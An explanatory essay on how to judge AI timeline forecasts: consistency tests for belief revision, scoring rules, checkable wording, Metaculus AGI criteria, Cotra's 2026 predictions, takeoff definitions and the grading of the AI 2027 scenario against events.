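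They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and only implausibly careless reporting could explain the excess. Some people were consistently worse than others. Among the most frequent forecasters, excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so forecasters with a reputation to protect might do better.

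Prices on the betting exchange Betfair followed the rule much more closely. They moved about 5% too much during sports events, or about 1% after Augenblick and Rabin dropped the smallest trades. This is some reason to trust movements in a crowd's forecast more than movements in one person's, though bettors on a football match get feedback far sooner than people forecasting AGI.

The test misses some errors that matter for AI forecasts. It detects a tendency to fall back towards 50%, so it would pass someone who moved from 50% to 75% on every question, even though those moves are predictable. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, it also hardly ever detected forecasters who started slightly wrong, at 60% where 50% was right, and then updated correctly on the evidence.

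### What the published medians can show

A list of dates is not enough to run the test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, without information about the spread, any series of expected values is compatible with consistent updating, however much it swings. If the forecaster's variance is known, a similar test works, because the squared movement of the expected value should on average match the fall in variance. Medians don't have to follow even the basic rule. To test the AI Futures Project's forecasters, someone would have to read the probability of one milestone by one date off each of their published curves, and do this for many forecasts.

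Lifland's older statements give a rough series of probabilities for AGI by 2036. In 2021 his view was roughly that of Karnofsky, who gave more than a 10% chance by that year. AI Futures Project records that he gave about 20% in July 2022. His median of 2038 in January 2024 implies a little under 50%, and his later medians all imply about 50% or more. The earliest figures were for transformative AI, so the comparison is loose. Most of the change came between July 2022 and January 2024, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2025 his median moved from 2031 to 2035, which looks like a large change on a chart of medians, but his probability for 2036 never fell below about 50%.

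Augenblick and Rabin's measure would show excess movement here, because Lifland's uncertainty rose as he approached 50%. It would show the same for anyone who moved from 10% to 50%, even for excellent reasons.

The delay in Kokotajlo's forecast, which newspapers reported as a retreat, returned his expected wait to roughly its 2022 length. In December 2022 his median was 2027, about four and a half years away, and in January 2026 it was December 2030, about five years away. The date had slipped by roughly three and a half years in just over three, which is close to what a constant yearly chance of arrival would produce. But he held 2027 for two years, which makes sense if progress in that time was better than he had expected, and then made the whole change within about a year.

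The long runs of earlier dates need more explanation. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, and Kokotajlo did so four times between 2018 and 2022. Uneventful years push a median later, so each of these moves needed news of faster progress than expected. There may have been that many separate surprises, or the forecasters may have reacted too little to one large surprise, the success of language models, and caught up over several revisions. In that case, by the third or fourth revision they could have foreseen the next.

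Forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues see this as a stronger signal because it is consistent across independent methods. It is good evidence that something important happened, but people using all these methods were watching the same few AI systems, so their agreement may reflect one surprise that they shared. If forecasters of every kind keep moving in the same direction, it is also reasonable to suspect that each move was too small.

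Underreaction tends to produce runs like these, while overreaction tends to produce reversals, such as the move to later dates in 2025 and then to earlier ones in 2026. A consistent forecaster will sometimes produce either. The November revision was very large, but it followed an event that had a probability of under 4% in the group's models, and the rule allows large revisions if they are rare.

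### Learning, overreaction and deference

The forecasters' own reasons give more to go on than the shape of the record. These are the ones in the log for July 2022 to November 2025:

| Date | Forecaster | New median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Lifland | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | Lifland | 2038 | Probably faster progress, such as GPT-4, and perhaps Cotra's update |
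| Mid-2024 | Lifland | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | Lifland | 2032 | Early results from his own model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 | Mainly Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the obstacles left after RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 | Results from the two April models |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
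| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 | Agreement with the direction of Greenblatt's analysis, after a conversation |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | Early results from the new model |

Of the nine entries, four mention something that AI had done or failed to do, four mention other people's views, and four mention the group's own models.

The clearest case of learning is from July 2022, when Lifland changed his mind because specific results came in higher than he had predicted. Revisions based on a forecasting model's output are harder to judge. People don't see all the consequences of their beliefs at once, so building a model can justifiably change their minds without any news about AI. But Lifland already suspected in April 2025 that the models' dates were too early, and had allowed for it. If he allowed the right amount, corrections to the models should not, on average, have changed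 his date. In July his date moved later by two years, although the evidence about programmers may account for some of that.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo mostly followed the new model even though he felt that AI was moving faster. A reader of AI Futures Project objected, "if you don't have confidence in your thoughts, why should I?" The 2026 revisions all went in the direction of his intuition, so he would have done better to give it more weight. But one case does not show that he should generally prefer his intuition to a model.

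Psychological research gives some reason to expect forecasters to overreact to each new AI system. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) modelled people who give too little weight to their prior beliefs, so their beliefs keep following the latest signals. A single model release is usually weak evidence about a date several years away, and a forecaster who publishes every few months has many chances to overreact.

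AI Futures Project gave its April 2026 post the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Revising in both directions is better than only ever moving one way, but a forecaster who overreacts to every release will do it too. In April, Kokotajlo lowered the required time horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which is the sort of revision to be suspicious of. If he had overreacted, later evidence should have led him to move his dates partway back, but so far it has led him to move them even earlier. In hindsight, the move to later dates in 2025 looks more like the overreaction.

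Deferring to colleagues can be reasonable. If nobody at the AI companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do expect one is slight evidence for it. But deference can lead people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose two forecasters with separate evidence start at 2028 and 2036, talk to each other, and both settle on 2032. A third then moves to 2032 because two people she respects agree on it. An outsider now sees three forecasters with the same date, but only two had any evidence, and neither would have chosen 2032 alone.

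Something like this has probably happened among the AI Futures Project's forecasters and their friends. Lifland moved towards people with earlier dates in 2024. Kokotajlo moved towards Lifland's argument in February 2025 and towards Greenblatt's that August, and in 2026 he chose a slower growth rate for coding uplift partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. In 2021, Lifland had discounted early dates because he thought people drawn to AI safety were selected for believing in them. The log contains no explanation of what had changed his mind about their judgement by 2024.

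The rule against predictable revision applies to conversations as much as to new data. If Kokotajlo expected that speaking to Greenblatt would make his date later, he should have moved it beforehand. Forecasters could check themselves by writing down a probability before and after each conversation. If their probabilities keep moving towards the view of the person they just spoke to, the forecasters are either too slow to account for views they already know or too easily persuaded.

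## What makes a forecast checkable

Forecasters can revise their probabilities consistently for years and still be wrong about AI. To find out whether they are wrong, someone has to compare their forecasts with events, which is hard when the forecasts are probabilities.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a claim is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "No company will have an Automated Coder before 2030" meets this standard, since a company having one in 2029 would refute it. But a single outcome can refute a probability only if that probability is 0% or 100%, so "There is a 20% chance of an Automated Coder before 2030" doesn't meet the standard. If one arrives in 2029, the forecaster can answer that one-in-five events do happen.

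Popper saw that no result strictly contradicts a probabilistic forecast, and proposed that scientists agree to treat very improbable results as refutations. They must then choose how improbable a result has to be. The AI Futures Project's August models gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's figures implied in November. That would refute the models at a threshold of 5%, but perhaps not at 1%.

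### Scoring probabilities

The usual alternative is to score many forecasts and compare the averages. The Brier score of a forecast is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(r), where r is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. Two forecasters who give an event 80% and 60% would score as follows:

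| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Log, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Log, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

One forecaster might give each of ten events an 80% chance, while a more cautious one gives each 60%. If eight of the events happen, the bolder forecaster has the better average Brier score, 0.16 against 0.20 (lower is better). If only six happen, the cautious forecaster has the better score, 0.24 against 0.28.

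Neither score rewards exaggeration or hedging. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is smallest when p equals q, so she does best by saying what she thinks. The same is true of the log score.

The Brier and log scores differ most for rare events. In January 2026, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that there was a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some population of AI systems by the end of the year. If that happened, Cotra's Brier score would be 0.99, and someone who had said 5% would score 0.90, hardly any better. Their log scores would be 5.3 and 3.0. The log score suits extreme claims better, though it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong.

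Judging forecasters by their scores requires many events. It takes about 140 forecasts to have a good chance of telling those that come true 70% of the time from those that come true 60% of the time. In late 2024, Metaculus used log scores to compare ten professional forecasters with the best of 44 forecasting bots on 96 questions. The professionals did better, but the p-value was 0.079, so chance could fairly easily have produced the gap. Superintelligence will arrive at most once, so nobody can build up a track record of predicting it.

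### What the wording has to settle

Scores also assume that everyone agrees on what happened. A forecast that strangers can score needs five things:

1. **An event that passes the clairvoyance test.** Imagine a judge who knows everything that will ever happen. If she would still have to ask what the forecaster meant, the wording is too loose.
2. **A deadline.** Without one, "not yet" is always an answer.
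3. **A probability.** "Likely" could mean 55% or 95%.
4. **A named source or judge.** Someone has to supply the facts, and someone has to rule on doubtful cases.
5. **A rule for failed conditions.** It should say what happens if an assumption turns out false or the source stops publishing.

Claims about AGI often can't be checked because they don't define the term. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. But he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Even someone who knew everything Astra could do would need to know which definition Brockman meant before they could check his claim.

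Sometimes a critic supplies the precise definition that a forecast lacks. Redwood Research took Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, proposed a more precise meaning that events could confirm or refute, and put the chance of the prediction coming true in that sense at about 6%. This makes the disagreement much clearer. But if the deadline passes without such an AI, Anthropic could say it had meant something weaker, so it is better for forecasters to write their own criteria.

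Naming a source can also cause trouble if the source's figures are wrong. In December 2024 Cotra forecast that the leading AI companies' annualised revenue would reach $17 billion a year later, and the survey's organisers put the result at $30.5 billion. Cotra had multiplied the organisers' 2024 figure of $4.5 billion by a growth factor that seemed reasonable. A friend later estimated that the 2024 figure should have been about $6.4 billion. The same factor would then have given $24 billion, so the starting figure may account for roughly half of the miss.

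### When the condition fails

The AI Futures Project's dates now assume development at full speed. If governments slow development, the usual practice is to leave such forecasts unscored. This causes problems when people disagree about what counts as a slowdown. A treaty that halts large training runs counts, but it is less clear whether a company holding back a model for three months of safety tests does. A forecaster whose date has just passed will be tempted to count that delay, so the forecast has to state the threshold in advance.

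Even with a clear threshold, the forecasts that can still be scored may be misleading. Suppose that in fifty of a hundred possible futures, AI would reach some milestone by 2028 at full speed. Governments are more likely to act when progress alarms them, so they impose a slowdown in thirty of these fast futures and in none of the slow ones. A forecaster who gives the milestone a 50% chance at full speed is exactly right. But scorers can use only the seventy futures without a slowdown, and the milestone arrives in just twenty of those, or 29%. She will probably look too optimistic about the technology because governments, sharing her view of it, slowed progress in many of the futures where the milestone would have arrived.

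She can avoid some of this by also publishing a 30% chance of a slowdown and a 20% chance that the milestone actually arrives by 2028, assuming a slowdown always prevents it. Scorers can check both forecasts whatever governments do. The 50% figure remains untested in thirty of the hundred futures, including most of those in which the technology moved fast.

Metaculus hosts a more extreme kind of conditional question, about the world five years after AGI. One is whether humans will be extinct by then, and its forecasters put the chance at 1%. Nobody can score the answers until Metaculus has ruled that AGI exists. Forecasters also risk no penalty by answering 0%, because nobody would be alive to score the question if humans were extinct.

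### The price of detail

A forecaster might give a 50% chance that a company will announce an Automated Coder in 2028. If that happens, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the company will be Anthropic, and if it is Anthropic, a 40% chance that the announcement will come before July. Her probability that Anthropic will announce an Automated Coder in 2028 before July is then 50% × 50% × 40%, or 10%. Each uncertain detail makes the forecast less likely and adds another way it could prove wrong.

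Popper thought scientists should prefer more informative claims because they run a greater risk of being proved wrong. A forecaster can make such claims without a heavy penalty if she states their probability. If she gives a detailed scenario a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, her Brier score is only 0.01, where 0 is perfect. If it does happen, she scores better than a rival who gave it 1%. Without a probability, readers cannot tell whether a failed detail was a confident prediction or just an illustration.

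The log score also lets people grade a story in pieces. If all three details come true, the whole story scores −ln(0.10) ≈ 2.30, the sum of the scores for each detail, 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.92. If the announcement comes from Anthropic in September instead, the first two scores stay the same and the third becomes −ln(0.60) ≈ 0.51, because she gave a 60% chance to a date after June. Grading in pieces requires a probability for each detail, given the ones before it, which scenario writers rarely supply.

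### Metaculus's tests for general AI

The two Metaculus questions on general AI have detailed criteria. For weakly general AI, a single system must pass four tests:

| Test for weakly general AI | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| A Turing test of the type that "would win the Loebner Silver Prize" | The prize no longer exists, but AI has passed other Turing tests |
| At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to | Met, on the count below |
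| A 75th-percentile score on the maths section of the SAT, a college entrance exam, with "less than ten SAT exams" in the training data | Score met; outsiders can't check the training data |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and "explore all 24 rooms" in under 100 hours of play | Not met, on the count below |

Blockchain News (2026) reported that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted every test except the Atari game as already met. The report credits models as old as GPT-3 and GPT-4 with passes. Counting those passes may be fair to the spirit of the question, but the criteria require one unified system to pass every test, so passes by different models don't resolve the question as yes.

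Whether an AI passes the Turing test depends heavily on how the test is run. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI at once, then picked which one they thought was human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right in 17 of 36 Finnish games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. But Metaculus's administrators read the Loebner criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Someone who knows that chatbots refuse to explain how to make chemical weapons can identify one with a single question, however intelligent it is.

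The Atari test is precise, but an AI could play very well and still fail it, because it requires visiting all 24 rooms of the first level. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player can finish the level after visiting only 15. In *TopoExplore* (2026), a specialised exploration program called Go-Explore reached every room in 62% of runs, taking a median of 42 million frames when it succeeded. At the Atari's 60 frames a second, that is about 194 hours, nearly twice the limit. Such a program also couldn't sit the SAT, and the makers of general models have little reason to have them visit all 24 rooms.

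The question on general AI has a harder set of tests:

| Test for general AI | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Far longer and harder than the tests above |
| Follow written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari | Needs a robot as well as a capable AI; chatbot results say nothing about it |
| Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions covering many subjects | Met by leading models |
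| Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a 2021 coding benchmark, at the first attempt | Outdated; developers now mostly report harder tests |

An earlier version of the third test, preserved in a copy of the Metaculus criteria, also required at least 75% in every subject. The copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 sets a minimum only for the average score. The change is sensible, since mistakes in one subject's answer key could otherwise delay the question's resolution, but it means older and newer forecasts are about slightly different events.

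Metaculus allows three ways to settle the question: a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could pass, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Brockman's remark about AGI would not count as a qualifying statement because it was not about these tests.

The criteria could be met before or after the intended event. All the tests are short, so a system might pass them and still be unable to handle a month-long project. The question would stay open if a system automated all office work but couldn't build the Ferrari. Using the crowd's date as a forecast of AGI also assumes that the forecasters read the criteria closely, and some may have answered with their own idea of AGI in mind.

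### Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026

Cotra's predictions of January 2026 had most of what a checkable forecast needs. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December, and about a 20% chance for each of five others. The AI could spend about as much on computing as a person would charge for the same task. Where direct tests were impractical, Cotra would rely on friends who understood current AI well.

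In August Cotra scored all ten on Planned Obsolescence, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol:

| Task | Chance given in January | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Not yet, but on track |
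| Make a decent visual novel with two hours of play | 80% | Probably done |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*, a new card game | 20% | Not yet |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Clearly not |
| Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not yet |
| Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, to match the best | 20% | Clearly not |
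| Write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish | 20% | Ambiguous |

The post calls a prediction "falsified" when AI has done the task. This is confusing for the first five predictions, where success counts in Cotra's favour.

The wording of Cotra's prediction about a mathematics paper differed from its intent. The text said "write a paper", but Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them. Cotra judged the prediction "beaten in spirit", although several people told Cotra that the agents still could not explain the work well enough to write the paper.

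If the answer is yes, the Brier score for this item is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it is no, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Suppose the rest of the table ends the year as it stood in August, with the visual novel counted as done and the birthday party as not done. The average over all ten items is then 0.16 with a no and 0.22 with a yes. Cotra should have expected a score of 0.16 from eight right answers out of ten, and answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. The ruling on one word therefore changes the average by 0.06, which is two-thirds of the difference between 0.16 and 0.25.

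The birthday party raises a different problem, because the prediction was about what AI would be *able* to do. Fable thought an AI had probably organised such a party already without anyone documenting it, and Sol disagreed. Cotra leaned towards Sol but suspected an agent might manage it if someone took enough trouble and paid more than they would want to for a child's party. January's budget rule helps here, since it implies that an AI should count if it could organise the party for no more than a human party planner would charge.

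The wording of a forecast can also change slightly. In January, the *Slay the Spire 2* standard was the win rate of a top player. In the August post, it was the win rate of a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", which is presumably easier to match. AI had met neither version, so the difference has not yet mattered.

Final scores won't be available until the deadline, and they will prove little about Cotra's calibration. A forecaster whose 80% claims come true only 60% of the time would still have about a 17% chance of getting at least eight of ten right. The predictions also aren't independent, since an AI that can make the long film can almost certainly make the short video. Cotra noted that easily specified tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI, so a list of checkable predictions may make progress look faster than it is on work that is hard to define.

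Besides the ten tasks, Cotra forecast some quantities as ranges. Her median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. The AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini has built a public forecasting exercise in which people also answer questions with ranges.

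A range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should contain the true value 60% of the time. Anyone can achieve that by mixing very wide ranges with very narrow ones, so a good score also has to penalise width. For a 60% range, the standard interval score is the width plus five times the distance by which the true value falls outside the range, and lower scores are better. Cotra's revenue range is $60–300 billion, which has a width of 240 in billions of dollars. If revenue comes to $150 billion, Cotra scores 240 and a rival who said $100–200 billion scores 100. If it comes to $350 billion, Cotra scores 240 + 5 × 50 = 490 and the rival scores 100 + 5 × 150 = 850.

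Cotra's range for METR's 50% time horizon starts at 15 hours. Cotra expected the 80th-percentile horizon to be too long for METR to measure accurately, and guessed that it would "really" be about 40 hours. If AI improves that much, nobody will be able to say exactly how far the forecast missed.

### A test for takeoff

Forecasts of takeoff are usually even vaguer than forecasts of AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts points out that people rarely say exactly what must happen to count as a takeoff.

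In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test for whether AI takeoff is slow or fast. Takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, far above the present rate of roughly 3%. Christiano expected a slow takeoff but put the chance of a fast one at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

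Such a takeoff could still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI output triples every year and simply adds to what humans produce:

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
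| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and slight growth in human output would take it past double. This takeoff therefore counts as slow, although annual growth rises from an ordinary rate to 100% within five years.

Christiano's wording leaves open whether the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. It has to, because otherwise nearly every takeoff would count as slow. Any year in which output doubles is itself part of a four-year interval in which output at least doubles, provided output doesn't fall in the other three years.

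The larger objection is that the test may come too late or never apply. AI could take control, or people could lose any chance of stopping it, before economic growth speeds up at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued for a fast takeoff, was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, provided that an AI's consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling. In that case, nobody would be publishing the output figures needed to check the forecast. In milder cases, measured output may miss much of the change. If AI makes half of all goods almost free and the rest only slightly cheaper, measured output may be much the same whether the first half became ten or ten thousand times cheaper. Christiano's test is still a big improvement on "fast" and "slow", because it would settle the argument in many of the futures where people survive.

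### A record without probabilities

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has published about ten predictions a year since 2018 and graded them the following year. Each prediction has a named event, a threshold and a deadline of about a year. The report never edits the wording afterwards, and it gives a reason for every verdict. Of 69 graded predictions, 33 were hits, 23 were misses and 13 were "partials", which were right in direction but failed some specific condition.

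The success rate is 48% if partials count as misses, 57% if they count as half and 67% if they count as hits. The choice mattered most for the latest batch, where two hits, five partials and three misses could give a success rate anywhere from 20% to 70%. The writers do the grading themselves and advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

Many predictions missed because they were too early. The 2018 report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The writers marked this as a miss in 2019, and by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. They kept the original verdict, which is the right policy because a deadline means little if forecasters can extend it afterwards. Other predictions got the trend right but named the wrong company, as one would expect,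 since naming a company makes an already uncertain claim less likely to be right.

Of the 69 predictions, 33 (48%) came true, but none had a probability attached, so nobody can say whether that is a good result. The writers argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of their predictions were about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Getting 33 right would be excellent if the typical prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, but it would show that the writers were badly overconfident if they privately thought each was 80% likely.

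## How a published scenario is graded against events

*AI 2027* is harder to score than a list of predictions, because most of its sentences describe a situation and only a few give a number and a date. Its authors therefore ask mainly how fast the world is moving along the path they described. Lifland and Kokotajlo set out the method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed, dated account of how the future will probably go.
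2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the account or going in a different direction. If they are following it, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the account.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the account to match.

The speed estimated in step 3 is the pace of progress. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means they take twice as long as in the scenario.

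### The pace of a single indicator

For something that has already reached the scenario's value, the calculation is a ratio of two waiting times, both counted from publication on 3 April 2025:

pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it actually took

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI did not reach that figure until October, so the rise took six or seven months instead of two or three. Lifland gave the authors' score for this, 44%, in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. Because the dates are given only to the month, the score could be anywhere from 28% (1 June and 31 October) to 49% (30 June and 1 October).

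Valuations also move in jumps, whenever investors agree on a new price. A few months after the grading, Lifland told readers of Second Thoughts that valuations were about on trend, so their pace had more than doubled. He was using prices from private-market trades, which valued OpenAI and Anthropic at slightly over the $1 trillion that the scenario gives for April 2026. OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion.

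If an indicator has not reached the scenario's value, a grader can find the earlier date when the scenario reached the indicator's current value.

### The February 2026 results

The first full grading appeared on 12 February 2026 and covered events up to the end of 2025.

| Indicator | In the scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of real coding problems | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
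| 80% time horizon | A typical model run with a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slightly faster | 1.04 |
| The same, against the graph the group first published | Much faster early growth | Slower | 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.16 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached in October | 0.44 |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising through 2025 | Year-end level close to the scenario's starting level | 0.17 |
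| Computing power | Several predictions | Mostly on schedule | – |

The revenue score is inferred from the reported average for revenue and valuation together, which was 80%. If valuation scored 44%, revenue must have scored about 116%.

By the middle of the year, AI had gained 2.5 of the 13 points the authors expected on SWE-bench Verified. By the end of December its score had reached 81%, a gain of nine points in nine months, whereas the scenario required 13 in at most five.

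There are two time-horizon scores because the group's widely shared graph contained a coding error. The graph showed horizons growing faster than the model implied, and actual progress fell well short of it, scoring 0.66. The other score, 1.04, compares actual progress with a model run that the authors picked from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. That is a fair test of the model, but 0.66 is the better test of what readers saw in April 2025. The higher score is also less reassuring than it looks, because when each doubling is faster than the last, much of the growth comes late, so progress can be on schedule in 2025 with the difficult part still ahead.

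The score for research uplift looks terrible, and Second Thoughts called it the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025 because METR's trial found, after the forecast was published, that AI tools had slowed programmers down. They thought uplift had since grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower level.

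That is a reasonable defence, and it shows that under this method any indicator that starts late and then grows at the scenario's rate will appear to catch up. At a pace of 17%, uplift covered 1.7 months of the scenario in the ten months to February 2026, so it was about 8.3 months late. If it then follows the scenario's curve with the same delay, after twenty months it will have covered 11.7 months of the scenario, a pace of 58%. The score will have more than tripled, although uplift will still be 8.3 months late.

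Most of the computing predictions were on schedule, except possibly the one about the largest training run. The authors thought that no leading company had trained a model with much more computing power than was used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Companies rarely publish such figures, so their view is largely a guess.

The authors went through the rest of the text passage by passage and judged most of it correct. As predicted, AI agents appeared as personal assistants and struggled to find users. One clear error was the gap between the leading American companies, which the scenario puts at three to nine months and the authors now put at zero to two. Readers found another error. In the scenario, a company uses its best model internally for months before the public gets anything similar, but by early 2026 the delay seemed to be about a month. AI Futures Project agreed and said it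 had forgotten to mention this.

### One average or another

Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at "roughly 65%" of the scenario's pace. They averaged the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then took the mean or median of the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Without this grouping, the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

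Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly arrived on time. A simplified example gives a similar gap between the two averages. Suppose the seven computing predictions have a pace of 100%, and the other eight, spread over four other categories, have a pace of 50%. The mean of all 15 predictions is then 73%, while the mean of the five categories is 60%.

The authors preferred the lower figure because they were less unsure about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI would be able to do with it. This is sensible, and it counts against any suspicion that they chose the most flattering average. But the choice makes a big difference when they rescale the dates. In the scenario the takeoff fills 2027, so it starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% those become about 32 and 51 months. The other averages give different dates:

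| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The start moves by eleven months and the end by seventeen, even though no facts are in dispute. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. Adding this slower growth to their forecasting model moved the takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, so their final dates depended a good deal on the model as well as on the grading.

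### The August 2026 results

Lifland and Kokotajlo later added a note to the February grading, raising their estimate of the overall pace to about 75% as of July. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of roughly 70–90%, depending on the indicators and the type of average used.

The two gradings used different lists of predictions. In August the authors dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. They skipped the computing budget of the story's leading Chinese company for lack of data, and split research uplift into separate scores for public and internal models. The dropped predictions included one of the worst results, on SWE-bench, and some good ones, on computing, so it isn't obvious whether the changes raised or lowered the average.

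If the two figures are comparable, events had sped up. Nine months at 65% is about 5.8 months of the scenario, and the 16.4 months to mid-August at 75% is about 12.3. Events had therefore advanced 6.5 scenario months in the last seven and a half months, a pace of about 86%. Some of this speedup is probably the effect described above, where a late start matters less as time passes.

The biggest error was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey the authors had chosen to measure this showed no change. They wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. That may well be true, but it would be a poor test if they could replace the survey whenever its results didn't match their impressions.

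They calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace. Mid-2027 is about 27 months after publication, and 75% of 27 is about 20, which puts the Automated Coder near the end of 2026 on the scenario's calendar. That is consistent with its being a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder, which the story dates to March 2027. At a 60% pace, the 20 months become about 34, which gives early 2028 and matches their date. The same calculation gives September 2027 at a 70% pace and February 2027 at 90%, the two ends of the range.

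The text did worse than in February. The authors thought the section on early 2026, about coding automation, had been very accurate, but that the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was "more of a miss". In that section, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and works hard to get them computing power. The authors thought they would have heard about this if it had happened. Traders on the play-money site Manifold gave a 9% chance that China would nationalise AI research, in the market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026*.

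Some details in the section held up better. The scenario puts Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. A capability index suggested a gap of four months, which the authors suspected was too short. They still thought 12% was a reasonable guess at China's share of computing power. But they did not think Anthropic and OpenAI were secure against insiders and major criminal groups, as OpenBrain is by then in the scenario.

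None of this affected the 70–90%, because the average includes no indicator for what the Chinese government does. Yet the race with China is the main reason people in the story hesitate to slow down. That race has hardly appeared in reality, but a reader who looks only at the pace would conclude that the scenario is just running a little late.

### Graders outside the project

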